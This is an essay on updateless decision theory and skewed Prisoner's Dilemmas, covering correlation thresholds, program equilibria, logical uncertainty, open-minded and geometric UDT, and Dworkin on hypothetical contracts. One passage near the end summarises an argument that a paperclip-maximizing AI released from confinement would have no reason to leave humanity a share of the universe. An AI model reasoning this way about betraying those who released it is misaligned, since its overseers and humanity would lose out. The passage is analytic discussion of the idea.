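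If the two sides of the skewed game are the types, mutual defection gives the advantaged type −3 and the other −30. Mutual cooperation gives them −2 and −20, which is better for both, so it qualifies. Submission does not qualify, because it gives the advantaged type −5, which is worse than −3. Treutlein calculates expected utility after each player has learned its type, partly because this allows players to have different beliefs. If the players instead choose policies before learning their sides, each expects −2.5 from submission and −16.5 from mutual defection, so submission qualifies too.

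His model therefore suits Jonii's original story, with its two real games, better than the version with one game and a coin.

Even before the players learn their sides, correlation does not single out the submission policy. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are still dependency equilibria, and so is a lopsided arrangement in which one player follows the submission policy while the other always cooperates. In that arrangement, the two players expect −1 and −12.5 respectively, both better than −16.5.

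Treutlein treats the choice among such outcomes as a bargaining problem. He suggests that players might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. If no deal means mutual defection, each player gains 14 from the submission policy, and the product is 196. The lopsided arrangement gives gains of 15.5 and 4, and a product of 62. No arrangement gives a higher product than 196, because the two gains can never add up to more than 28 and submission splits that total equally. This is a fairly good reason to expect two similar agents to settle on submission, but both must first accept the same bargaining theory.

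### How much correlation is enough

The other player need not be a perfect copy. Suppose it adopts the agent's policy with probability q and otherwise always defects. The submission policy is then worth −2.5q − 17.5(1 − q), or 15q − 17.5. Always defecting is worth −16.5 in either case. Submission is better when

15q − 17.5 > −16.5

which means when q exceeds 1/15, or about 7 per cent. For other payoffs, at even odds, the condition is

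q > (P − S) / (k(T − P)).

The threshold is 1/3 at k = 2 and 1/150 at k = 100. Always cooperating is harder to justify because, on the same assumptions, it beats always defecting only when q is above 2/3, however large k is. The unequal stakes make submission look odd, but they also lower the q it requires.

The quantity q measures how far the other player's policy varies with the agent's own, not the chance that the other player will submit. If the uncorrelated opponents in the example always submitted when advantaged, instead of always defecting, the threshold would still be 1/15. An agent should defect if it is certain that its opponent will give way whatever the agent's own policy is. But suppose the agent puts the chance that its opponent has the submission policy at 10 per cent if the agent adopts that policy itself, and at 2 per cent if the agent always defects. The difference of 8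 percentage points is above the threshold, so giving way is justified even though the opponent will very probably defect. Hamilton's rule in biology is a similar inequality for altruism between relatives, with relatedness in place of q.

Treutlein accounts for partners who may not reason the same way by dividing each type into cooperators, whose choices are correlated with one another, and others, whose choices are independent of the cooperators' choices. An agent then multiplies the gain it expects from each type by the probability that a player of that type is a cooperator. He notes that this discount may differ between types, because an agent may find it easier to believe that players of its own type are cooperators. In a skewed game against an alien, the agent's whole gain depends on a player of another type, so it should apply the heavier discount to all of it.

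A two-player meeting avoids one difficulty that Treutlein illustrates. In his example, a player can produce 2 units of utility for each of two types, or 3 for its own type and none for the other. If it has one partner, equally likely to be of either type, generosity is worth 4 to the player and selfishness 4.5, even when their choices are perfectly correlated. This is because half the time the partner shares the player's type and would do more for it by being selfish. With ten partners, generosity is worth 22 and selfishness 18. In the skewed game the opponent is always on the other side, so generosity can be the better choice without many partners.

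### Players with different goals

The calculation so far takes q as given. Treutlein does too, and he leaves aside how anyone could tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other. This is hard to tell when the agents are a human and a paperclip maximizer. Hofstadter's two schoolchildren could be sure of getting the same answer because they were both dividing 507 by 13. If one of them had to divide 1,014 by 26 instead, both would still get 39, but neither could infer this without knowing the other's numbers. Similarly, two agents may both choose the policy with the highest expected utility while having different utilities. To treat the other's policy as varying with its own, each needs some reason to think that the other's utilities lead to the same policy.

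*Superrational types* uses the Battle of the Sexes to support its restriction to symmetric games. In this game, two people want to go out together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet.

| | Second player: boxing | Second player: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: boxing** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player: ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both must make the same choice, the first player wants it to be boxing and the second wants it to be ballet, so reasoning can't lead both to the same answer. Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. The paper gives 1/3 and 2/3 as the shared probabilities of boxing that are best for the first and second players respectively, but those values minimise their payoffs. The best values are 1 and 0, which conflict even more sharply, so the conclusion still holds.

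The paper counts an action as superrationally justifiable if, assuming everyone chooses the same action, no other action would be better for any player. Cooperation meets this definition in the skewed Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation gives one player −2 and the other −20, while mutual defection gives them −3 and −30. But the definition considers only outcomes in which both players make the same move, so it can never recommend that one of them submit.

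*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* drops the requirement of symmetry, but it doesn't lead to submission either. It uses only the order of each player's payoffs, so 1 versus 1,000 is the same as 1 versus 2, and the stakes factor has no effect. It also eliminates any outcome that gives a player less than it could have guaranteed alone. This rules out submission by the advantaged player, who would get −5 when it could have guaranteed at least −3.

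Defenders of submission can reply that choosing before the roles are known restores the symmetry, as it does when a referee decides who moves first. If both players adopt "submit when advantaged, defect when disadvantaged", they have chosen the same policy, even though one will cooperate and the other defect. Each player only has to conclude, by its own standards, that this policy is best.

That reply fails in several kinds of game. In the Battle of the Sexes, players who might turn out to prefer either boxing or ballet value "always boxing" and "always ballet" at 1.5 each. The symmetry gives them no reason to pick one over the other, and they get nothing if they pick differently.

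It also fails if the players' stakes factors are very unequal. Suppose the human's factor is 10 and the alien's is 1.2, with the payoffs otherwise as before. Using the same form of calculation, the human prefers submission (−2.5) to mutual cooperation (−11), while the alien prefers mutual cooperation (−2.2) to submission (−2.5).

The reply also fails for a player who had no real chance of being on the other side. The biologist Alan Grafen argued that when winning contests matters a great deal for an animal's reproduction, evolution will not favor respecting an asymmetry that always puts the same individual in the losing role. He called such asymmetries divisive because the consistent losers have no incentive to respect them. For the reply to work on an updateless agent, the agent's prior must give it a real chance of being on the other side, and the two players' priors must be similar enough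 to recommend the same policy.

### Credibility and source code

The sceptic in the LessWrong thread, who had objected that prisoners can't make enforceable promises, thought the skewed game required even more assumptions. A player would need to bind itself and rely on others in similar situations to do the same, without knowing that those others exist. The sceptic compared this to meeting a stranger in the street who claims to be carrying out a counterfactual mugging. It would be foolish to pay, because the stranger is far more likely to be running a scam. In the usual puzzles, the player is certain that the strange story is true, and the sceptic complained that the skewed game removes this certainty.

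A participant on the other side replied that people were developing decision theories precisely to get good outcomes without the "crutches" of precommitment and negotiation. Another thought all these problems had real-world counterparts and linked to a post that replaced Omega with Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions.

The commenter who stated the updateless argument probably conceded too much by granting that the players must be able to verify each other's commitments. When k is 10, the agent needs only a 1-in-15 dependence between the two policies, which is much weaker than verification. But the policy of the sceptic's stranger may not depend on the agent's even that much. Anyone can claim to be updateless, and the policy of a player who claims this but always defects doesn't depend on the agent's at all.

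If the players are computer programs, they could read each other's source code. Game theorists study this possibility as program equilibrium. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. In the skewed game, both players could submit a program that checks whether the other program is identical to it. If so, it cooperates when advantaged and defects when disadvantaged. Otherwise, it always defects.

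If both players submit this program, each can expect −2.5. A player who submits any other program will face one that always defects, and can expect −16.5 at best. Neither player gains by switching alone, so this is an ordinary equilibrium, and even a causal agent would accept it. The players can have different goals, because the program refers only to which side each is on, but they need a way to establish their sides that neither can fake.

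A player who already knows that it is advantaged gets −5 by submitting the cooperative program and at least −3 by submitting one that always defects. Access to source code can therefore replace correlated choice in the argument only if the players commit to their programs before they learn their sides, or are updateless.

Requiring identical text is also fragile, since one extra space would make both programs defect. A more tolerant program searches for a proof that the other program will follow the submission policy against it, and follows that policy if it finds one. Each program's choice then depends on the other's, but by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, two such programs can still find the proofs they need if they have enough time to search.

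Neither design determines which bargain the players should write into their programs. One player could submit a program that follows the submission policy only if its opponent always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. If the other player reads this program before choosing its own, it does best by always cooperating and accepting −12.5 instead of −16.5, while the first player expects −1.

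## Which prior over the two sides

With a stakes factor of 10, an agent does better under the submission policy than under mutual cooperation unless it is more than about 87 per cent sure of being on the advantaged side. A wide range of priors therefore favours submission, but the agent still needs a basis for choosing one. It has seen only one game, in which it has little at stake, and none in which the positions are reversed.

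### Bananas

The sceptic in the 2010 thread kept returning to this gap. A player knows that one skewed game exists and has no evidence of others skewed about equally the other way. The sceptic argued that it would therefore be irrational to accept the worst outcome in this game because the same conduct might be beneficial in dilemmas that exist only in theory. The sceptic compared this to the possibility that some entity horribly tortures an innocent person every time the sceptic eats a banana. Without evidence that this happens, the sceptic won't eat fewer bananas.

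The commenter who had stated the updateless argument asked in return what evidence a player has that the games are unbalanced in its own favor. Players don't know which dilemmas they will meet, so they should prepare for all of them.

The banana analogy is better than it looks, because it has the same structure as the argument for giving way. In both, a small, certain loss would bring about a large benefit that the agent can't observe. The sceptic can still eat the banana, because one can just as easily imagine an entity that tortures somebody whenever the sceptic leaves a banana uneaten. There is no evidence for either entity, so the two possibilities cancel out. The improbability of the torturer isn't enough on its own to justify eating the banana, since even a minute chance of sufficiently bad torture would outweigh a snack.

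Imagining an opposite case can also cancel the benefit of cooperating. In the worked example, the agent loses 2 by cooperating when it is advantaged, and the other player's matching policy saves it 30 when it is disadvantaged. But an agent with no evidence about other games could also imagine a being like No-mega that takes 30 from anyone with such a policy. If the agent gives both possibilities equal weight, the two 30s cancel and only the loss of 2 remains.

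There is some evidence for the reversed game, though, whereas nobody has ever seen a banana cause torture. An advantaged player can see that its opponent has ten times as much at stake, so it knows that players sometimes end up in that position. But the player can't see whether it could have been in its opponent's position itself.

The commenter's question doesn't settle that, because a lack of evidence for an imbalance is not evidence of a balance. The usual argument from ignorance to even odds is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to rank. Its answer depends on how one lists them. If the list is "I am advantaged" and "I am disadvantaged", each gets 1/2. If the list is "every game favors my side" and "half of the games do", the chance of being advantaged is 3/4. At k = 10, the agent should give way on either answer. At k = 2, the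 limit is 4/7, so the agent should give way if it settled on 1/2 but not if it settled on 3/4.

### Coins, records and mere possibilities

The commenter meant the argument to cover a coin toss, reversed games that really happen, and reversed games that merely could have happened. These three cases don't support it equally well.

If both players know that a fair coin assigned the sides, the prior is 1/2. No evidence of other games is needed, because the argument relies only on this game and the way the coin could have landed instead. A player may still object to taking a loss once it knows its side, but it would be objecting to updateless choice rather than to the prior.

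Players might instead have a record of many games. Suppose humans had less at stake than their alien opponents in 700 games out of 1,000. A human who is about to play, and doesn't yet know the stakes, has a 70 per cent chance of being advantaged. The submission policy is then worth −3.5, against −7.4 for mutual cooperation, so the answer to the sceptic's question is that the human should give way. If humans had been advantaged in 950 games, p would be over the limit and the human should not give way. But the sizes of the stakes matter too, and giving way would still be justified if the stakes factor were above 28.5 in the other fifty games, where humans had more at stake.

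The single game the sceptic pointed to is also a very short record. A player with no idea how often games favor its side might start by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all n games so far have favored it, the next will do so with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). One game raises that probability from 1/2 to 2/3. At k = 10, the player should keep giving way until its first six games have all favored it, which raises the probability to 7/8.

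An updateless agent can get the same result. Its policy can depend on what it has seen, as in Dai's urn example, so it can adopt the policy "give way until six games in a row have favored me", as long as its opponents have seen the same record.

A player with neither a coin nor a record knows only that the game could have been reversed, which doesn't establish any odds. Giving way anyway because the stakes are large would be risky. The minimum chance of being disadvantaged that justifies submission shrinks as k grows, and is about 1.5 in a million when k is a million, so anyone could talk such an agent into giving way by describing a large enough stake. The argument works for a coin, and for a record if the numbers come out right, but the sceptic was right that the mere possibility of a reversed game isn't enough.

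### Paperclips, staples and a digit of pi

In 2012, Wei Dai asked about players whose uncertainty comes only from not having done a calculation, rather than from a random event like a coin toss. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, an agent wakes up as a paperclip maximizer. Omega explains that it calculated the millionth digit of pi, found that it was odd, and put the agent in control of a universe. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a different universe and given control to a staple maximizer. The agent checks the digit with its internal calculator and gets the same result.

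| Millionth digit of pi | Who gets control | Paperclips the universe can produce | Or staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximizer | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Even | Staple maximizer | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

A staple maximizer then asks for control. Before the agent knew the digit, it would have wanted to agree that whichever of them won control would give it to the other. This swap would have raised its expected number of paperclips from 5 × 10⁹ (a 50% chance of 10¹⁰) to 5 × 10¹⁹ (a 50% chance of 10²⁰).

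In this bargain, the winner gives up 10¹⁰ units of what it wants so that the loser can have 10²⁰ units of what it wants. One commenter pointed out that the two are in a full Prisoner's Dilemma as long as neither knows which of them will win, although only the winner ultimately has a decision to make.

The skew is so large that the exact prior hardly matters. If p is the probability that the digit is odd, the paperclip maximizer gains from the agreement when

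(1 − p) × 10²⁰ > p × 10¹⁰

which holds whenever the chance of an even digit is above about one in ten billion. Only near-certainty rules the deal out, and the agent's calculator supplies it.

Dai saw a problem whether the staple maximizer is right or wrong. If it is right, an agent should honor deals it would have made without knowing logical facts that it does know. Dai asked how far to push this, and what deal the agent would have made if it didn't know that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staple maximizer is wrong, perhaps the agent should also have refused the swap before it knew the digit, when swapping looked ten billion times better.

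He thought real negotiators could face the same question. Suppose two people are building an AI together but disagree about its goals. They could agree now on a weighted average of what each wants, though the weights will probably look wrong once they learn how capable the AI is. They could program in both sets of goals and let the AI set the weights later by a formal bargaining rule. Or they could follow the staple maximizer's reasoning and bargain as though they knew even less than they do.

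### How a digit differs from a coin

People readily assign probabilities to arithmetical statements they have not yet proved or disproved. Uncertainty about such statements is called logical uncertainty. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and expects readers to give each value from 0 to 9 a probability of about 1/10, although nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one way to handle logical uncertainty, called logical induction, which gives each arithmetical sentence a price, as if it were a stock, while a slow process of deduction produces more and more theorems. An agent can therefore have sensible odds before a proof arrives. Dai raised the separate question of whether the agent should keep using those odds in its bargains afterwards.

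The agent can describe the other outcome of a coin flip without contradicting itself, because the mathematics is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails. But if the millionth digit of pi is odd, a world in which it is even is impossible, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. So it isn't clear what could make it true that the agent would get 10²⁰ paperclips in such a world.

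This difficulty also affects the theories that updateless agents rely on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that there is still no well-defined mathematics for what would have happened if a deterministic algorithm had produced a different output. Its framework avoids this problem by making the agent uncertain about which program it is running, so that its choices are evidence about what similar agents do. That could provide the correlation between two players. But this agent chooses actions for their future consequences, so it has no obvious reason to hand over a universe once it knows the digit.

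One participant in the discussion of Dai's post argued that the agent should keep control. They reasoned that versions of an agent in different situations coordinate by working out a plan from what they all know. The plan must leave out how the coin landed, because one version sees heads and another sees tails. But it can include the digit of pi, which either player can calculate, and the versions then place no value on a universe that arithmetic rules out. The loser therefore has nothing to offer, and the winner can "take the whole pie".

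The reply was to imagine that Omega explains everything before the agent can calculate the digit, and offers to let it rewrite its own decision theory. It seems right for the agent to become one that will hand over control. But then an agent that plans to take the whole pie has a reason to rewrite itself, and UDT was supposed to remove such reasons. The participant who had defended keeping control changed position more than once and finally admitted to not knowing how to think about such decisions, and the other participant didn't know either.

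A follow-up post from March 2012, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, restates the problem as a counterfactual mugging with a digit in place of the coin. An argument in the discussion of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* treats this version as a bet. An AI that can't calculate the digit has to write a program that can, and Omega will ask the program for money only if the digit is odd. The AI decides only whether the program pays when asked. Writing one that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. An AI that thinks both equally likely values this bet at $4,950, as it would with a coin, so it writes a program that pays even after the program has proved that the digit is odd.

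Someone objected that the program could calculate the digit first and let its answer depend on the result. That would usually help, but it makes no difference here because Omega makes its request only when the digit is odd, so the request already reveals the digit's parity. The commenter who proposed the bet was still uneasy and conceded that the argument might show only that probabilities are a strange way to represent logical uncertainty.

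### How much to forget

The bet argument doesn't determine where to stop. The parity of the millionth digit is as necessary a truth as 1 + 1 = 2, and the two differ only in how much work it takes to find them out. Any line between them therefore depends on the abilities of a particular reasoner.

One commenter suggested basing the prior on what the agent knew when it could first have committed itself, which for an AI would be what its programmers knew. If they knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, their AI could treat the first as settled and go on treating the millionth as uncertain when it bargains. Another participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* took this to mean that an updateless agent would need a "logical prior" over mathematical statements, which fixes its creator's arbitrary "logical degrees of caring" from the start. Such a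 prior would be definite, but two AIs whose programmers had happened to do different calculations would honor different deals.

Whether the agent should cooperate may depend on how Omega chose the digit. One commenter thought that the agent should cooperate if Omega used a quantum coin to pick a number N between 1 and 84 and then looked up the Nth digit. In that case the digit depends on chance, and the agent really could have been on the other side. If Omega instead searched for a round number whose digit was odd, the answer would depend on its motives.

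Similarly, about half of the known digits of pi are odd, so an agent that meets many Omegas, each using a different digit, does well by paying all of them. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether this was allowed. One said that using a prior over Omegas was cheating, and another said that it broke the rules of the thought experiment by bringing in players from other ones. Real bargains have no such rules, and an agent that expects to face many of them is right to consider them all. It still has to decide which bargains to group together. "Digits of pi that I haven't calculated" is a natural group, but no natural group of doubtful sums includes 1 + 1 = 2.

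### Priors that grow

An agent's prior may also leave out possibilities it has never thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry about an AI that commits to a policy early, before a rival can, and later thinks of something that would have changed its mind. They call an agent closed-minded if it sticks to the old policy regardless. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the beginning, given what it can conceive of now, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior. It gives the new possibility the weight it should have had all along, but unlike an agent that updates in the ordinary way, it still takes into account outcomes that failed to happen.

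Their example is a game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent can predict her policy. If she always dares, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0, but a crazy predictor dares whatever her policy is, so they crash and she gets −10. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, she gets −1 with either kind. If the probability of a crazy predictor is c, always daring has an expected payoff of −10c, so she should swerve when the predictor dares if c is above 1/10.

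Now suppose Alice had never thought of crazy predictors until she saw this one dare. If she decides that she should have given them a probability of 1/2, she swerves. But a normal predictor dares because it can foresee that daring will give her this idea. Alice then gets −1 against an opponent who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent can always have the policy that is best by its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the best policy because an agent that refuses to be exploited will crash into any predictor who really is crazy.

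The sceptic's player can be in Alice's position. Suppose it had never considered a game with the stakes reversed, and its disadvantaged opponent describes one. An open-minded player asks what probability it should have given to being in the disadvantaged role from the outset, and at k = 10 it gives way if the answer is above 3/23, or about 13 per cent. If both would otherwise have cooperated, the player then loses 3 and its opponent gains 20. Disadvantaged players therefore have an incentive to describe reversed games, whether or not any exist.

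Commenters under *Open-minded updatelessness* discussed whether open-minded agents violate conservation of expected evidence, the principle that one can't expect new evidence to move one's beliefs in a known direction. A player could use this principle to protect itself against a disadvantaged opponent's story. If every such opponent would tell the same story, hearing it gives the player no evidence about how common reversed games are.

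The theory also doesn't specify what the player's original odds should have been. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities the same when a new one turns up, but it doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new one, which is the number the player needs.

### Lizards and learning

Abram Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, gave a different reason for letting the prior change. In the example, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always referring to the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. If paying was right the first time, the same calculation makes it right every time, so an agent following UDT pays forever. Demski expected many readers to grow uneasy about this, and more so if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

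His other example, which doesn't depend on patience, is an agent whose prior gives a 50 per cent chance to being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update everywhere else. Even when the agent learns that it is on Earth, it will refuse to pay Omega, for the sake of the rewards it would have had in Lizard World. It would refuse to give way in a skewed game for the same reason. The agent's choice depends on its whole prior, even though the coin in the story may be fair, and people who apply UDT to a puzzle usually assume that the prior contains only the puzzle.

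A participant in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asked whether this problem was specific to UDT. An ordinary agent might never eat an apple because it is so confident that a God rewards people after death for abstaining. A reasonable prior would give such gods little weight, and presumably the lizards too. This is the same argument as in the banana example, and it has some force. But an agent that updates can disregard the lizards as soon as it sees that it is on Earth. An updateless agent can't, so it depends much more on starting with a reasonable prior.

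Demski explored a compromise he called Eventual Learning. The agent follows UDT using the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and as it gets older, that earlier time moves forward without limit. He didn't claim that rationality requires this. In a skewed game, the result then depends on how long the player has known its side. A player that has just learned its side still acts on the odds from before it knew, and may give way. A player whose advantage comes from a lifelong condition, such as great wealth, eventually stops giving way to people who lack it.

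He also argued that agents don't know which prior is right. Suppose people design an AI to use the human prior, and have narrowed this down to two candidates. A superintelligent AI could work out which is correct, and its designers would want it to do so and act on the answer rather than average the two forever. If people are similarly unsure of their own priors, they have a reason to revise them.

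### Bargains between hypotheses

In the same essay, Demski suggested that the parts of a prior might bargain with each other. In a toy version, an agent has $500 and Omega will ask it for $100 five times, all on the same coin toss. The agent maximizes the product of its wealth on heads and its wealth on tails, rather than their average. It does best by paying twice, which leaves it with $300 if the coin lands one way and $20,500 if it lands the other.

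*Geometric UDT* (2025), his next essay on the subject, turns this into a definite proposal. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and, for each one, takes what it would get by updating as the fallback. It then picks the policy that maximizes the product of the gains over these fallbacks. This applies the Nash bargaining solution, which Treutlein used for bargains between players, within a single agent.

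In the worked example, the result depends on how the agent divides its uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose the fallback is mutual defection. If the agent has a single hypothesis in which a fair coin assigns the sides, submission gains it 14 and mutual cooperation gains it 5.5, so it chooses submission. If "I am advantaged" and "I am disadvantaged" are separate hypotheses, submission would leave the advantaged one with −5 instead of −3, a loss of 2. Mutual cooperation gives the two hypotheses gains of 1 and 10, and no policy, even a randomised one, gives a higher product of gains.

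Something similar happens if the agent believes in the coin but also gives some credence to a hypothesis in which its side always has the advantage. Submitting would leave it worse off under that hypothesis, so it settles for mutual cooperation. This fits the earlier verdict on coins and bare possibilities rather well, since such an agent submits if it knows about a coin but not if it only suspects there was one.

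Demski acknowledged a weakness in *Geometric UDT*, though he thought it could probably be reduced. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite utilities, no policy can improve on the fallback under both. The product can't rise above zero, so the agent has no reason to choose another policy over the fallback, even one that would be better under every other hypothesis.

An agent may not keep the prior it starts with. Supporters of strict UDT say that an agent that updates has an incentive to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would not rewrite itself too. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) has since sketched basic results of that kind for several versions of UDT. Such results need assumptions, and one commenter had already questioned an important one. A person's decision about how to program an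 AI probably correlates with other people's decisions, while the AI's decision a thousand years later would correlate with those of other advanced AIs. An agent that rewrites itself to honor a bargain may therefore lose the correlation that made the bargain worthwhile.

### Two agents, two priors

All of these proposals let an agent choose how much to set aside, so two sensible agents may choose differently. A 2024 critique by one of Demski's collaborators centres on this problem. An agent can benefit from learning a fact, but acting on it ends the agent's cooperation with versions of itself in worlds where the fact is false. No rule for weighing the benefit against the lost cooperation is right for every prior. Agents with different priors will weigh them differently and may end up with incompatible policies.

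Suppose, in the worked example, that one player's prior gives it even odds of being advantaged, so it cooperates when advantaged and defects when disadvantaged. The second player's prior gives it a 95 per cent chance of being advantaged, so it does the reverse. Both then cooperate when the first player has the advantage and defect when the second does. Both are updateless and calculate correctly, but if a fair coin actually assigned the sides, they average −16 and −11.5 when each could have averaged −2.5.

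A defender of UDT objected that updateless agents don't avoid information. For them, learning means responding to news as their past selves would have wanted, so news can't hurt them. The critic accepted this description but thought it moved the problem to the past self, which has to decide in advance which news to respond to. In Chicken, a past self that expects most opponents to yield will decide to dare regardless of what it later learns, and two agents with such priors will crash. The critic thought that even superintelligent AIs probably wouldn't converge on the same degree of updatelessness.

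One way to reduce the disagreement is to let the subject matter determine what players update on. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a commenter proposed being updateless about physics but learning about logic, and a respondent to the critic suggested something similar. On this view, a player gives way if a coin put it on the advantaged side and keeps its universe if a digit of pi did. This answers Dai's question about 1 + 1 = 2, and players don't have to value impossible worlds.

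The proposal also gives up the gain from Dai's swap, unless the players can bind themselves before they do the calculation. The critic also objected that philosophers have long doubted there is a sharp boundary between logical and empirical knowledge, and that some agents might refuse to respect it if they could profit by not learning something. The proposal still seems the best available for skewed games between strangers, because who has more at stake depends mostly on physical facts rather than mathematical ones.

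Even a shared prior doesn't help players whose choices don't depend on each other. An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 applies this to the hope that an AI that wants only paperclips would leave humanity a few stars in return for being released when people could have kept it locked up. Suppose people release it because they guess it has a 50 per cent chance of giving them half the universe. They would have released a treacherous AI on the same guess, so the AI gains nothing by giving them a share. It has a reason to share only if their decision depended on what this particular AI would later do, and people who understood it that well could probably have built a friendly one instead. Promising to reward copies of the AI out of humanity's half wouldn't help either, because an AI that gave up half the universe and got back 1 per cent would have 0.51 of a universe's worth of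 paperclips instead of a whole one. The essay extends the argument to a single star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable resources, arguing that a superintelligence could become almost perfectly certain that the humans hadn't known what to look for. It acknowledges that this figure is a guess and that an AI with little use for its last star might be more generous.

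## Why keep a bargain that was never made

Suppose all the conditions introduced so far hold: a fair coin assigned the sides, both players know this, and they reason so much alike that their policies vary together. At a stakes factor of 10, the submission policy is worth −2.5 ex ante, before a player learns its side, and the next best shared policy is worth −11. Ex post, once a player learns that it has the advantage, submitting gives it −5, while defecting would have given it −3.

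Correlation no longer helps, because the disadvantaged opponent defects whether both players follow the submission policy or both always defect. The policy would have saved the player 30 if the coin had landed the other way.

Therefore, if the player still has a reason to submit, it must come from the merits of the policy before the toss. People can agree on every number in the example and still disagree about whether that reason applies after the toss.

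### An agent that needs no binding

Supporters of submission start from what the agent would have done if it could have prepared before the toss. Two correlated agents that update would each have paid up to 8.5 for a device that held them both to the submission policy instead of mutual cooperation. Updateless agents don't need the device. Their supporters point out that the only change after the toss is that the agent has seen the coin, and that it can still work out every consideration that made the device worth buying.

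In a LessWrong exchange about counterfactual mugging, a critic accepted that agents should commit themselves to paying in future cases, but asked why a commitment that an agent would have made, and never did, should matter in its present case. The critic gave an example with higher stakes, in which the agent must lose a hand because doing so would have saved its life if the coin had landed differently.

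A defender replied that people do decision theory ahead of time, to guide their later choices. From that standpoint, the coin could still land either way, and the better policy is obvious. The defender added that agents exist before and after any single problem. Somebody builds them or they evolve, and the defender saw no difference in principle between that earlier process and thinking ahead.

The critic found this circular. A policy "does better on average" only if the average includes the branch that didn't happen, and whether to include it is the point in dispute. The defender replied that the critic's argument is circular too, because ignoring that branch on the grounds that the agent knows it is unreal already assumes that agents should update. Both charges seem fair. But before the toss, an updating agent would choose to become updateless for this game, while an updateless agent would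 not choose to switch. This is probably the best argument for submission, although it is about which kind of agent to be, and the advantaged player is already one kind or the other.

The critic had come to accept updateless choice because of a different puzzle, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It also pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that considers only the result it sees refuses every time and gets nothing. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it does better in each branch and there is no need to average over the two.

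The skewed game has no such feature. An agent that submits on the advantaged side does worse there than one that always defects, and nothing makes up the difference. The puzzle shows that an agent's conduct in an unreal branch can affect what it actually gets, but not that the agent should accept a net loss for the sake of such a branch.

### Dworkin's poker hand

Political philosophers had argued over a similar question for decades. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions. He argued that the principles they would choose are just. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin granted that these people would choose as Rawls expected, but asked why their choice should matter to people who never made it. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, is "no contract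 at all", whereas a real one gives the parties a reason to keep it even if one of them misjudged their own interests.

One of Dworkin's examples is a poker game in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player suggests throwing in the hand. Another refuses because he knows he is about to win, although before the deal he would have agreed to throw in any such hand. Dworkin thought that pointing out this hypothetical agreement only draws attention to how fair and sensible the suggestion is. If the player can answer the argument from fairness, the hypothetical agreement gives him no further reason to throw in the hand.

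In another example, a man doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth and would accept $100 for it. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

The advantaged player resembles both men, and it can't appeal to fairness because it cares only about its own payoffs. But the player's opponent would have submitted if the coin had landed the other way, while nobody has said that the painting's buyer would have made a similar concession. Suppose the painting was equally likely to be worth $150 or nothing. Selling it for $100 on Monday would then have gained the owner $25 on average. An updateless owner might still hand it over on Wednesday, but only to a buyer who would have paid $100 even if it had turned out to be worthless, and few buyers would do that.

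Dworkin was also asking when it is fair to enforce a principle against someone who objects. Nobody forces the updateless player to submit. It submits because that policy has the highest expected utility by its prior, and the imagined agreement only helps explain the calculation. Dworkin can therefore be right about hypothetical contracts without refuting the case for submission.

Dworkin's distinction between two kinds of interest comes closer to refuting it. A person's antecedent interest depends on what they know at the time, so betting on the horse with the best odds is in their antecedent interest even if the horse loses. Their actual interest is to bet on the winner, even if the bet was silly. Before a race, selling a ticket on a longshot for twice what it cost might be in someone's antecedent interest, but it doesn't follow that the buyer may take the ticket for that price when the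 longshot is about to win. Dworkin concluded that a choice made in great uncertainty is a poor guide to what one may fairly impose on someone who now knows much more, and an updateless agent imposes such a choice on itself.

He did accept hypothetical consent in some cases. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may consider whether the man would agree to a transfusion if he were awake. The answer depends on what the man would want at the time and in the circumstances of the treatment. An updating player asked for its consent in its actual circumstances, with little at stake, would refuse to submit.

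### Two veils and a prior

Rawls called his imagined situation the original position, where people choose from behind a "veil of ignorance". The economist John Harsanyi had used much the same device in 1953. Like an updateless agent, the people behind the veil choose a rule before they know whether they will gain or lose from it. The two cases differ in the odds the choosers use, whose interests they consider, and why anyone should obey the result.

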